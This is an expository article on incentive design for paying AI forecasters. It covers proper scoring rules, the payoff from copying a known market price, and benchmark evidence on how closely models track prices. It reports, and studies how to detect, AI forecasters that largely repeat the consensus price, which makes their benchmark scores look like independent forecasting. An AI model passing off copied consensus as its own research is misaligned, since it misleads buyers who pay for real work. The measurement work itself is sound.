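# Paying AI forecasters for real work instead of copied consensus

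## Why an honest forecast may involve no work

Information elicitation is the study of how to pay people for information so that they report it accurately. It draws on economics, statistics and computer science. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2024) describes it as the design of incentives for strategic agents to provide information. The field began with weather forecasters, whose probability of rain can be checked only against whether it rains the next day. AI forecasters now raise the same problem. These are systems, usually a language model with a search engine, that take a question about the future, such as whether a bill will pass by June, and return a probability.

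Suppose a buyer has such a question and can already see a prediction market on it. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies roughly a 70% chance. The buyer still hires an AI forecaster, hoping to learn something the price doesn't reflect, and promises to pay more for a more accurate forecast. The forecaster can see the price too. It can spend money on searches and computation to produce its own forecast, or it can submit 70%. Under the usual payment rules, 70% is an honest answer and earns nearly as much as a researched forecast, so it is often more profitable after subtracting the cost of the research.

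### Payments that make honesty the best policy

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and the eventual outcome into a payment. Some natural formulas reward exaggeration. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%, and who is paid the probability she gave to whichever weather occurs. Her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she tells the truth, but 0.7 if she claims to be certain of sun.

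A scoring rule is proper if reporting the probability it actually believes always maximizes a forecaster's expected payment. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected payment. For an AI system, "belief" can simply mean the probability it would give if its answer had no consequences. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

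Two strictly proper rules are much better known than the rest. Write r for the reported probability, and x for the outcome, with x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it does not. The Brier score, or quadratic score, is the squared error (r − x)², and lower is better. To make a payment of it, the buyer subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by the largest sum on offer:

payment = $100 × [1 − (r − x)²]

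The logarithmic score is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. It has no floor: a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity. (Some authors, Neyman among them, add up the squared errors on "yes" and on "no". That doubles the Brier score of a yes-or-no question and leaves the best report where it was.)

For the Brier payment, the proof that honesty is optimal takes one line of algebra. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects a squared error of

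p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, the uncertainty left in the question. The first term is zero when r = p and positive everywhere else, so reporting the true belief gives the highest expected payment. For the logarithmic score, the slope of the expected score with respect to the report is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive below r = p and negative above it.

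Both proofs assume a forecaster who cares only about the average payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use the same payment formula to show that a risk-averse forecaster may misreport. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 and reports it receives either 93.75 or 43.75, which averages 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 for certain, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer that. An operator who sells thousands of small forecasts can mostly ignore this risk because the luck evens out, but one whose income for the month depends on a single question cannot.

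### What research is worth to the forecaster

The proof that proper scoring rules reward honest reporting holds wherever the forecaster's belief came from. One forecaster may have read four hundred pages of committee transcripts and another only the market price, and each does best by reporting what it believes. If the second one believes the market, its honest report is the market price. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, note that any proper rule gives forecasters a reason to report their predictions truthfully, but not every proper rule gives them a reason to first gather information that takes effort to get.

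The strength of that reason depends on the shape of G(p), the expected payment to a forecaster who believes p and reports it. For the Brier payment, G(p) = $100 × [1 − p(1 − p)]. This curve is lowest at p = 0.5, where the expected payment is $75, and rises to $100 at p = 0 and p = 1. It is convex, meaning that between any two of its points it lies below the straight line joining them.

Every proper rule has a convex G. If the report is fixed and the belief varies, the expected payment is a weighted average of two fixed sums, so it traces a straight line. Under a proper rule an honest forecaster always gets the highest of these lines, so G is their upper edge, which is convex. The converse, named after the statistician Leonard Savage, gives a way to construct proper rules. It starts with any convex curve and its tangent at the reported probability. A rule that pays the tangent's height at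 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it does not, is proper. Border (2019), in *Convexity and incentive design*, credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with stating a version of the theorem without proof in 1956. Savage gave his representation in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later supplied a rigorous version.

Convexity is also what gives research its value. Before the research, a forecaster with no information of its own holds the consensus, c. Afterwards it will hold one of several possible beliefs, q. Those later beliefs must average out to c, since a forecaster who expected the research to push its number up should have moved the number already. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, measure the incentive to work by the difference

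gain from work = average of G(q) − G(c)

The forecaster does the research only if this gain exceeds its cost.

If the consensus is 0.7 and a piece of research is equally likely to move the forecaster's belief to 0.9 or 0.5, the Brier payment works out as follows.

| What the forecaster does | Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
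| Copies the consensus | 0.7 | $91 | $51 | $79 |
| Researches, and the evidence is favourable | 0.9 | $99 | $19 | $91 |
| Researches, and the evidence is unfavourable | 0.5 | $75 | $75 | $75 |

Before starting the research, a forecaster expects to earn $83, the average of $91 and $75. A copier expects to earn $79. The work therefore adds $4, so if the searches and computation cost $5, a forecaster that wants to make money skips them and honestly reports 0.7.

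A forecaster that pretends to have done the research expects to earn less than one that copies. If it still believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 to look original, its expected payment is 0.7 × $99 + 0.3 × $19 = $75. The rule therefore rewards honest reporting, but it also makes copying the best option for a forecaster that does no research.

The problem is older than AI forecasting and easy to recognise in people. Li and colleagues encountered it in peer grading, where students forecast the marks teaching staff would give their classmates' work. A student who knows that the average mark is 80% can forecast 80% for every submission without opening one.

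Under the Brier payment, the gain is $100 times the average squared distance between the consensus and the later belief. In the example, the belief moves by 0.2 either way, and 0.2² = 0.04, so the gain is $4. Because the distance is squared, the incentive fades quickly as the consensus improves. Research that moves the belief by 0.1 gains $1, and research that moves it by 0.02 gains four cents. At a consensus of 0.7, even research that settled the question, taking the belief to 0 or 1, would gain only $21. Neyman generalizes this to any proper rule with a smooth G. The value of new information is then the vertical gap at the new belief between G and its tangent at the old belief. Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence, and for the Brier score it reduces to the squared distance.

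With the logarithmic score, the same research gains about 0.10 units. The buyer must still decide how many dollars a unit is worth, and because the score has no floor, no scale can keep the payments between $0 and $100, as the Brier payments are. Comparing the two rules is of little use until the buyer sets the most a forecaster can win or lose.

One remedy is to scale up the payments. The gain in the example is 4% of the top payment, so research that costs $10 needs a top payment of more than $250. At that level, the buyer expects to pay about $207 to a forecaster who does the $10 of research, and $197.50 to one who copies the consensus. A buyer with an unlimited budget could use any strictly proper rule to fund any informative research, so Li and colleagues fix the range of payments and look for the rule with the largest gain within that range. When the buyer knows the consensus, some rules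 do better than Brier's.

Liu and Saona express the same condition as a threshold, the highest cost at which the agent will still look at the evidence. In their model, the agent knows its own cost and the principal does not. This seems right for AI forecasters too, because a buyer will rarely know what an operator's searches cost or how far they were likely to shift the forecast. A buyer who receives 0.7 therefore cannot tell whether the forecaster skipped the research because it was too expensive or did it and ended up agreeing with the market.

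Payments distinguish a worker from a copier only slowly. On three in ten questions like the one in the table, the worker earns less than a copier would have, because the event happens despite unfavourable evidence or doesn't happen despite favourable evidence. The worker's advantage averages $4 a question, with a standard deviation of about $16.50, so a buyer would need to see around 70 independent questions of this kind before the expected advantage was twice its standard error.

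### What the buyer loses

Copying the market price can be sensible. The price is often a good forecast, perhaps better than any the forecaster would reach unaided, and it would be useful to a buyer without access to the market. But the buyer here can already see the price, and pays an expected $79 for a copy of it.

The larger loss comes from the decisions that research would have changed. Suppose the buyer is considering a venture that costs $600 and returns $1,000 if the event happens. At a probability of 0.7, the venture is worth $100 on average, so the buyer goes ahead. With the research, the buyer would go ahead at 0.9, for an expected $300, and stay out at 0.5, for nothing, which averages $150. The research is therefore worth $50 to the buyer but only $4 to the forecaster. If it costs $40, the forecaster won't do it, even though it is worth doing.

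McCarthy had this gap in view from the start. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the 1956 paper was about a weatherman who can run experiments at his own expense. The buyer wants honest probabilities from him, and also wants him to run whatever experiments the buyer would choose, given the weatherman's costs and the buyer's stakes. McCarthy's solution was to sell the weatherman the business, along with a fair side bet on the weather at the odds that held before any experiment. In the example above, a forecaster who owned the venture would collect the whole $50 and would happily spend $40 on research. McCarthy also named the practical snag, which is that the contractor may not be able to afford the business. (The letter mentions an error in the 1956 paper, spotted by a colleague named Gleason, that affected the case of just two possible weathers. The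 theorem for yes-or-no questions therefore rests better on Savage's work and on Gneiting and Raftery's proof.)

Copying also makes the consensus less informative. A price carries information because some traders have found things out and bet on them. If ten forecasters contribute to a crowd estimate of 0.7 and all of them copy it, the estimate stays at 0.7 whether the unread evidence points to 0.9 or 0.5. An onlooker may well mistake their agreement for confirmation. As the estimate goes stale, research would move beliefs further, and the gain from work grows with the square of that movement. At some point one of the ten should therefore find it profitable to look, provided that it realises how stale the estimate has become. Errors too small to make research profitable for anyone would remain, however much they mattered to a particular buyer.

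### Paying the operator and rewarding the model

"Paying" an AI forecaster can mean two things. In the ordinary sense, the money goes to an operator, the company or person who runs the system. The operator decides which model to use, how many searches to buy and how long to let the model reason, and pays the bill for that effort. Neyman's comparison with weather forecasting fits this case well. Since the 1990s, meteorologists have run ensembles, typically five to a hundred simulations from slightly different starting conditions, and each extra simulation takes time, energy or computing power. An operator who wants to maximise profit keeps adding runs as long as they raise the expected payment by more than they cost. This works even if the model wants nothing, because the operator does all the calculation about the $4.

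In the other sense, payment is a reward in training, a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's parameters so that behaviour which scored well becomes more frequent. The same mathematics applies because, as Frongillo and Waggoner point out, a scoring rule is a machine-learning loss function with the sign reversed. The economic reasoning applies less well, because no one in the training run weighs $4 against a bill. Research is penalised or limited only if the developer arranges it, for instance by subtracting from the reward for each search or by capping the length of the model's reasoning. Without such a penalty or cap, even a four-cent gain favours research in principle. In practice, the algorithm has to detect that gain among scores that vary widely with the outcome, while looking up a price and repeating it is presumably easy to learn.

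A buyer of forecasts usually controls only the payment. The operator may have bought the model from a developer who trained it on some other reward. If the model learned in training to repeat the market price, it will keep doing so even when the contract makes research profitable for the operator.

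## Measuring how much a forecaster copies and what its work adds

A buyer can't tell from one forecast that matches the market price whether the forecaster did any research. With a few hundred forecasts on questions that have since resolved, and a record of the price beside each one, the buyer can estimate how closely the forecaster follows the price and, separately, whether its departures from the price improve its forecasts. The second estimate matters more, because a forecaster could avoid copying by adding random noise to the price, and its forecasts would then be worth less than a copy.

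### A procedure for the buyer

For each question, the buyer first computes the copier's score, which is the Brier score the forecaster would have received by submitting the price it could see when it answered. The buyer then subtracts this from the forecaster's own Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, so if the average difference is negative, the forecaster beat the price. To estimate the margin of error, the buyer can use a bootstrap, which means redrawing the questions at random a few thousand times, with repeats, and seeing how much the average varies.

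A little algebra shows what the difference consists of. Write c for the price, x for the outcome (1 or 0) and m for the forecaster's move away from the price, so that its forecast is c + m. Then

forecaster's Brier score − copier's Brier score = m² − 2m(x − c)

A forecaster that copies the price has a score difference of exactly zero. Any other forecaster takes a penalty of m² for moving away from the price, and offsets it only if its moves tend to be toward the outcomes. Suppose the price is 0.7 and the evidence supports 0.8. Reporting 0.8 improves the expected Brier score by 0.01, reporting 0.9 doesn't improve it, and reporting 0.95 is worse than copying. A forecaster can therefore find real information and still score worse than the price by overreacting to it.

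To catch such cases, the buyer can regress the outcomes on the price and the forecast together. In the simplest version the two weights add up to 1, and the buyer looks for the share w of each move that it should have accepted:

w = average of m(x − c) ÷ average of m²

The weight w is about 0 if the moves carry no information and about 1 if they are the right size. The forecaster's average difference from the copier is (1 − 2w) times the average of m², so the forecaster beats the price on its own only when w is above one half. When w is between zero and one half, the forecaster loses to the price but still improves it in a blend, so a buyer who looked only at the head-to-head score would drop a forecaster worth keeping.

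These calculations measure what the forecasts add for a buyer who already has the price, but not how the forecaster produced them. To learn that, the buyer can run the same model on the same questions with and without the price in its prompt. The difference between the two runs' scores measures how much the price helped the model, and the difference between the copier's score and the score of the run with the price measures how much the model improved on the price.

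### Copying on ForecastBench

Most of the public evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks it issues 500 questions, half from datasets such as economic series and half from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Manifold. On the "Tournament" leaderboard, entrants may use any tools, and the prompt for each market question includes the platform's probability, which is usually about ten days old by the submission deadline.

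In the October 2025 results, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any AI model on market questions, although several newer models were competing. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, attributes this to several models copying the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and differed from it by a median of half a percentage point. Those prices were out of date by the deadline, when anyone could look up a newer one. Copying also obscured how fast the models were improving. Scores on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year on the Tournament leaderboard, and by 0.036 on the Baseline leaderboard, where models received neither prices nor tools.

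The leaderboard does not show the copier's score, but *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026; the author is pseudonymous) calculates it from the benchmark's public data and code. ForecastBench reports accuracy on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets 50. The index scores on market questions as of 11 August 2026 were as follows.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
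|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copier of the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Copier of the live price at the deadline | 72.26 |
| Median superforecaster forecast, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the top-ranked AI system | 76.6 |

The baseline models are the clearest case because they answered the same questions with and without the price, in 2,916 matched pairs. Without the price, they did barely better than a coin flip. Seeing it helped in 29 of 30 runs, but they still scored worse than if they had simply repeated it. These models had no access to news, so they had little basis for departing from the price, but they did so anyway.

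Dominus also tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions each. With so many tests, a few entries will seem to beat the price by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

That result is a little less damning than it sounds. The test compares the 442 with the live price at the deadline, which was up to ten days newer than the price in the prompt, although Dominus describes them as losing to the price they saw. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would trail the live price by about 0.0076 Brier points and, over enough questions, could end up among the 442. Against the price in the prompt, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75%) score at or below the copier, with no allowance for luck either way. An entrant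 with a search tool could have looked up the live price and copied it to score 72.26, which would beat most of the field.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.41. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The Institute cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation, and that the overlapping margins of error fitted parity better than an AI lead.

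Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, replied within days. Its *Not So Fast* objected that the Institute was comparing constantly improving machines with a snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Some superforecasters had made a related complaint, reported in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that AI developers get many attempts to beat one fixed human score. *Not So Fast* also noted that the July announcement did not mention the 0.994 correlation from the previous autumn. Nobody had checked whether the new leaders were forecasting independently or, in its words, "aggregating market prices with extra steps".

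As further evidence, Good Judgment cited a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The newspaper's AI system did as well as the market, and wrote in its reasoning for one meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system below 90%. This is suggestive, but the test covers only a handful of meetings, and being right by that margin is worth little. Under the $100 Brier payment in the earlier examples, moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens earns an extra 64 cents.

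The objection about copying also applies to the humans. All 90 market questions in the superforecasters' set came with a price, and Dominus quotes one superforecaster writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The two sides were also arguing about different comparisons. An AI system can match the superforecasters whether or not either beats the market price, but a buyer who already has the price cares mainly about whether a forecaster beats it. The superforecasters beat the live price by 0.0173 Brier points on 57 questions (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354), and Cassi beat it by 0.0220 (0.0055 to 0.0403). On the $100 payment, these edges come to about $1.73 and $2.20 a question.

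Neither edge is statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that they don't need to be, because other people had singled out these two forecasters before the analysis. The argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human baseline from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, which the Institute picked out because it already led the leaderboard, so some of the forecasts that put it there, whether lucky or skilful, probably count again in the test. The published index is also a poor guide to how a forecaster changes from month to month. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts changed, because the growing pool of resolved questions had become harder for the markets. The score for copying the live price fell from 76.31 to 72.26 over the same months. The Institute has announced a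 new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should at least remove the two-year gap.

### Why resemblance doesn't prove copying

Of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench, 77 have a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard is within half a percentage point of the price 67% of the time. This entry may be copying the price, but many of these matches could occur without copying, because about half the market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%. Any competent forecaster will answer close to 1% on a question priced at 1%.

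Good research also moves forecasts closer to the market price, so a measure based on that closeness can mistake research for copying. The AIA Forecaster, built by a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, uses several agents that search the news independently and a supervising agent that resolves their disagreements. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, ran it on 1,750 questions from open markets while withholding the prices and blocking the main prediction-market sites. The average squared distance between its forecasts and the prices was 0.0910 without search and 0.0522 with search. Some of that drop may be second-hand copying, since news articles quote market odds, but more likely the system was reading the same news as the traders.

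A buyer who controls the prompt could measure copying by altering the market price shown in it for a random sample of questions. A pure copier's forecast would change by the same amount as the price, while a forecaster with its own evidence would change its forecast less. The buyer would then discard the forecasts made from altered prices. ForecastBench allows a weaker check without deception, because the price in the prompt often differs from the live price. Exact matches with the prompt price would suggest that the forecaster copied it from there, and exact matches with the live price would suggest that it looked the price up.

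Another approach is to hide the forecasts worth copying. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, does this in FutureEval, a series of tournaments between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros"). It keeps the Pros' forecasts private and gives the bots only an hour and a half to answer each question. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. In the second quarter of 2025, the best ten bots combined scored −20.03, meaning that they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 questions (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), a difference of about 1%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, with a p-value of 0.935.

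The bots could not have achieved this by copying the Pros, but it is less clear whether they could see some other crowd forecast. Some of the numeric questions also ran on the platform's main site, which publishes its users' median forecast, and a bot that searches the web may find market prices for related events. FutureEval is good evidence that bots have become nearly as accurate as strong human forecasters, but it isn't designed to measure what they add to a public consensus.

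### Adding and removing the price

ForecastBench's matched pairs vary the price but not the research. Alur and colleagues varied both on the 76 prediction-market questions in an early ForecastBench set. The figures are Brier scores.

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| AIA Forecaster with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| The price alone | – | 0.096 |

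Once again, a model that had the price but could not search did worse than the price alone. With search, it did better by 0.021 Brier points, or $2.10 a question on the $100 payment.

Search improves the score by 0.028 when the model has the price (the right-hand column) and by 0.031 when it doesn't, so having the price reduced the value of the research by only about a tenth. For a buyer deciding whether to pay for research, this comparison is more useful than the one Alur and colleagues stress. They say the price substitutes for search, since giving it to a model that doesn't search closes about 42% of the gap between searching and not searching. All of these gaps are rough because there were only 76 questions. The experiment was also retrospective, so a search could turn up the answer. The developers estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information, and found on a larger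 set that removing every flagged response hardly changed the score.

Forecasters can also move toward a consensus even when they have reasons to avoid it. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) ran three copies of the model DeepSeek V3.2 side by side and let each see only the average of the group's forecasts. Their forecasts converged over the simulated months, while those of copies running alone drifted apart. The group converged even though its instructions said that each agent's score depended on beating the others, which should favour distinctive information. However, the agents had only read about this incentive and had not been trained on it, and their accuracy was about the same in both conditions.

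### How much weight the forecast deserves beside the price

The 76 questions make the AIA Forecaster look better than it is, because the market price was comparatively inaccurate on them. Alur and colleagues therefore built a harder test from 322 actively traded markets in politics, economics and technology, taking the price and a forecast at five dates in each market. On these 1,610 questions, the system was less accurate than the price, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111. They then ran the regression described above, with weights that add up to 1.

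The best blend gave the AI forecast a weight of 0.33 and the market price a weight of 0.67. The 95% interval for the AI's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, but the true interval could well be wider because five snapshots of one market are not five independent tests. The blend scored 0.106 on questions left out of the fitting, better than either the AI forecast or the market price alone.

With a weight of 0.33 and a deficit of 0.015, the formula for w implies that the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points. The system had found real information but moved roughly three times as far from the price as that information justified, which helps explain why it did worse than the price on its own. A buyer who took a third of each move, about seven points, would have done better than one who took the whole move or ignored it. The improvement on the price was about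 0.005 Brier points, or 50 cents on the $100 payment, so the forecasts would be worth buying only if they were cheap or the decision had high stakes.

On the easier set of 76, the AI forecast received a weight of 0.87, and blending in the price did not help. The value of the same forecaster's work thus depended heavily on the price it was blended with, so a weight estimated on one platform may be useless on another.

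### Whether more effort improves the forecast

Even if research as a whole improves on the price, a buyer needs to know whether more of it would improve the forecast further. FutureSim tests this for one model by replaying the news day by day from late December 2025 to the end of March 2026, while agents forecast 330 events without access to anything published later. Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 at all five of its reasoning-effort settings. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the agent's top answer was right, increased with effort up to the "high" setting but didn't improve further at "xhigh", the highest. Probability scores followed the same pattern. Without reasoning, they were so bad that the agent would have scored better by giving no forecasts. The agent also made many more searches and other tool calls at "high" than at lower settings, so the experiment can't separate the value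 of thinking from the value of looking things up.

Final accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9% when no new articles were added after the first day. In another variation, the agent took up each question separately, one day before the answer became known, with no limit on searches. Its accuracy reached 31.2%, about double its accuracy with the results of a single query. But its Brier score was no better than in the ordinary simulation, because it spread its probabilities badly over the possible answers, so a buyer paying by that score would have paid nothing extra for the gain in accuracy.

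The other comparisons also favour more reasoning effort, at least from a low starting point. Metaculus ran eight models in FutureEval in both a standard and a higher-reasoning version, and the higher-reasoning version did better every time. If effort made no difference, that would happen about once in 250 tries, though the results are not fully independent because all eight pairs faced the same questions. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.56 to 11.3.

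How a forecaster organises its work can matter as much as how long it thinks. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents start with a quantitative model, such as one that turns a share's recent volatility into the chance that its price will cross a threshold. The agents then adjusted the result for news the model left out. The study compared this method, AuditForecast, with an ordinary agent that searches and then settles on a number. Both used GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 90 Polymarket questions. AuditForecast was more accurate at all three levels. The ordinary agent got much worse at low effort, while AuditForecast changed little. AuditForecast also needed far fewer searches at medium and high effort.

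On larger sets of questions, AuditForecast with GPT-5.4 also beat the market price, scoring 0.1225 against 0.1494 on Polymarket and 0.0870 against 0.1060 on Kalshi, a US exchange (lower is better). This contrasts with the record on ForecastBench, and the choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Many of the Polymarket questions asked whether a share price would cross some threshold, and on these the volatility formula beat the market price even before the agent adjusted for news. Forecasts about shares on the same day also tend to be right or wrong together, so the 831 questions provide less evidence than 831 independent ones would.

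Search quality and repetition affect accuracy differently. Alur and colleagues measured these Brier scores for the AIA Forecaster, without its final corrections, on the full early ForecastBench set of 498 questions.

| Research method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Weaker search provider, three fixed queries | 0.1217 |
| Weaker provider, agent chooses its own follow-up queries | 0.1182 |
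| Better provider, three fixed queries | 0.1174 |
| Better provider, agent chooses its own follow-up queries | 0.1140 |

The whole range is 0.009. The cheapest form of search made almost no difference, which may be why earlier studies concluded that search didn't help. In a separate comparison, a single run scored 0.1182 and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. Ten times the computation improved the score by 0.0042, and most of that gain came within the first five runs. Similarly, winning bots in Metaculus' *FutureEval* used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, against 1.0 for the rest. People who build better bots may also use more sources, so this doesn't prove that a second source would help a given bot.

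Few of these studies measure the cost of accuracy in dollars. Cao and colleagues compared costs on 142 questions and found that AuditForecast was cheaper per question and more accurate than three "deep research" agents, which browse dozens of pages and write long reports. In FutureSim, a full run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 15 cents a question, and about $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. Qwen3.6 Plus took the fewest actions, gave forecasts on only 36.7% of the questions and performed worst, so an operator's spending is evidently a poor measure of how much work its forecaster did.

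A forecaster's own work seems most useful on questions where the market price is near 50%. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, without showing them the prices. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the ten, had a Brier score 17% lower (better) than the market's just after opening and 83% higher just before the close. In markets priced between 40% and 60%, its score was 30% lower than the market's, and seven of the ten models beat the market. In markets priced below 10% or above 90%, every model did much worse than the market. When Claude disagreed with the price by more than 20 percentage points, it was closer to the truth in 81% of cases in the 40–60% range and 20% of cases in the near-certain markets.

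The percentages exaggerate the losses near the close, when the market's own error is so small that a modest absolute deficit becomes a large percentage. They also have no margins of error, and they come from markets with a median trading volume of only $35,000. But the pattern is consistent with the Brier payment formula. Research that settled a question completely would gain $25 on the $100 scale at a price of 50%, but only $4.75 on average at 5% or 95%.

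More searching did not always help either. It improved all ten models' overall scores but made the forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. Claude did best when it made between four and seven searches, and did worse than the market again when it made more than twelve. Lee and colleagues caution that the model chose how often to search and may have searched most on the hardest questions. Even so, a buyer who paid per search would have paid the most for some of Claude's worst forecasts.

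## Choosing a scoring rule when the consensus is known

A buyer who pays for accuracy instead of searches must choose a scoring rule. The Brier payment rewards research only weakly. In the running example, where research moves the belief from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5, it raises the forecaster's expected payment by $4. A buyer who knows the consensus can more than triple that gain by choosing a different proper scoring rule, without raising the top payment.

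### The best rule under a cap

Li and colleagues study a forecaster who decides only whether to do a given piece of research. The buyer chooses the convex curve G, which gives the honest forecaster's expected payment at each belief, to maximize the gain from work. Every payment must lie between zero and a cap, here $100. The buyer doesn't need to know what the research costs, because the rule with the largest gain makes the research worth doing even at the highest cost that any rule could cover.

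The best curve is V-shaped, with two straight lines that meet at the consensus, c. Any other curve that respects the limits can be replaced by two straight lines joining its points at 0, c and 1. Because the old curve is convex, it never rises above these lines, so the forecaster expects at least as much as before at every belief the research could produce. A copier expects the same as before, because the height at c is unchanged, so the gain from work cannot fall. The payments also stay within the limits, because the slope of each line lies between the old curve's slopes at 0 and at 1.

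On a V-shaped curve, the gain has a simple form:

gain from work = (slope of right-hand line − slope of left-hand line) × D

D is the average rise in belief above the consensus, counting any fall as zero. Since the later beliefs average to c, D is also half the average distance the belief moves. Because D depends only on the research and the slopes depend only on the payments, the buyer should make the difference in slopes as large as the cap allows, whatever the research might find. The largest difference is the cap divided by c or 1 − c, whichever is greater, so the buyer needs to know only the consensus.

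### The running example

With a consensus of 0.7 and a cap of $100, the rule gives the forecaster two options. A report below 0.7 pays $100 if the event doesn't happen and nothing if it does, which is worth 0.3 × $100 = $30 to a copier. A report above 0.7 must also be worth $30 to a copier, or the lowest point of the V-shaped expected payment would move away from the consensus. It therefore pays $30 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $42.86 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

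| What the forecaster does | Belief | Option | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the consensus | 0.7 | Either | $42.86 or $0 | $0 or $100 | $30.00 |
| Researches, and the evidence is favourable | 0.9 | Above | $42.86 | $0 | $38.57 |
| Researches, and the evidence is unfavourable | 0.5 | Below | $0 | $100 | $50.00 |

The forecaster's expected payment is $44.29 if it does the research and $30 if it doesn't, so the research adds $14.29. Research that costs $5 was unprofitable under the Brier payment but is now well worth doing.

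In market terms, the buyer has given the forecaster $30 to bet at the market's odds. The $30 buys either about 42.86 contracts at 70 cents each that pay $1 if the event happens, or 100 contracts at 30 cents each that pay $1 if it doesn't. A forecaster without information of its own has no reason to prefer either side.

The V-shaped rule has its greatest advantage when research moves the belief only a little. The table shows the gain at a consensus of 0.7. In every row except the first, the belief is equally likely to move up or down by the stated amount.

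| What the research does | Gain under the Brier payment | Gain under the V-shaped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Settles the question | $21.00 | $30.00 |
| Moves the belief by 0.2 | $4.00 | $14.29 |
| Moves the belief by 0.1 | $1.00 | $7.14 |
| Moves the belief by 0.02 | $0.04 | $1.43 |

The V-shaped gain shrinks in proportion to the movement, while the Brier gain shrinks with its square. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the best rule's gain is a fraction g of the cap, the Brier payment's gain may be only g². They also show that this weakness is largely unavoidable for a buyer who doesn't know the consensus, because no single rule chosen without knowing it can guarantee more than 32 times what the Brier payment guarantees. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using the consensus to set the payments.

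### The ceiling on any capped rule

Even the V-shaped rule cannot offer much on a question that looks nearly settled. Suppose the research would reveal the outcome for certain. Under any rule, a copier can skip the research and claim to be certain that the event will happen. If it does happen, the copier earns exactly what the fully informed forecaster earns. If it doesn't, the copier earns at least zero and the informed forecaster earns at most the cap. The informed forecaster can therefore come out ahead only when the event fails to happen, which has probability 1 − c. A copier who claims certainty in the other direction limits the gain to c times the cap in the same way. Together these give

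gain from learning the truth ≤ cap × min(c, 1 − c)

Less informative research cannot gain more, so this ceiling applies to all research on the question. The V-shaped rule reaches the ceiling. With a $100 cap, the ceiling is $50 at a consensus of 50%, $30 at 70%, $5 at 95% and $1 at 99%.

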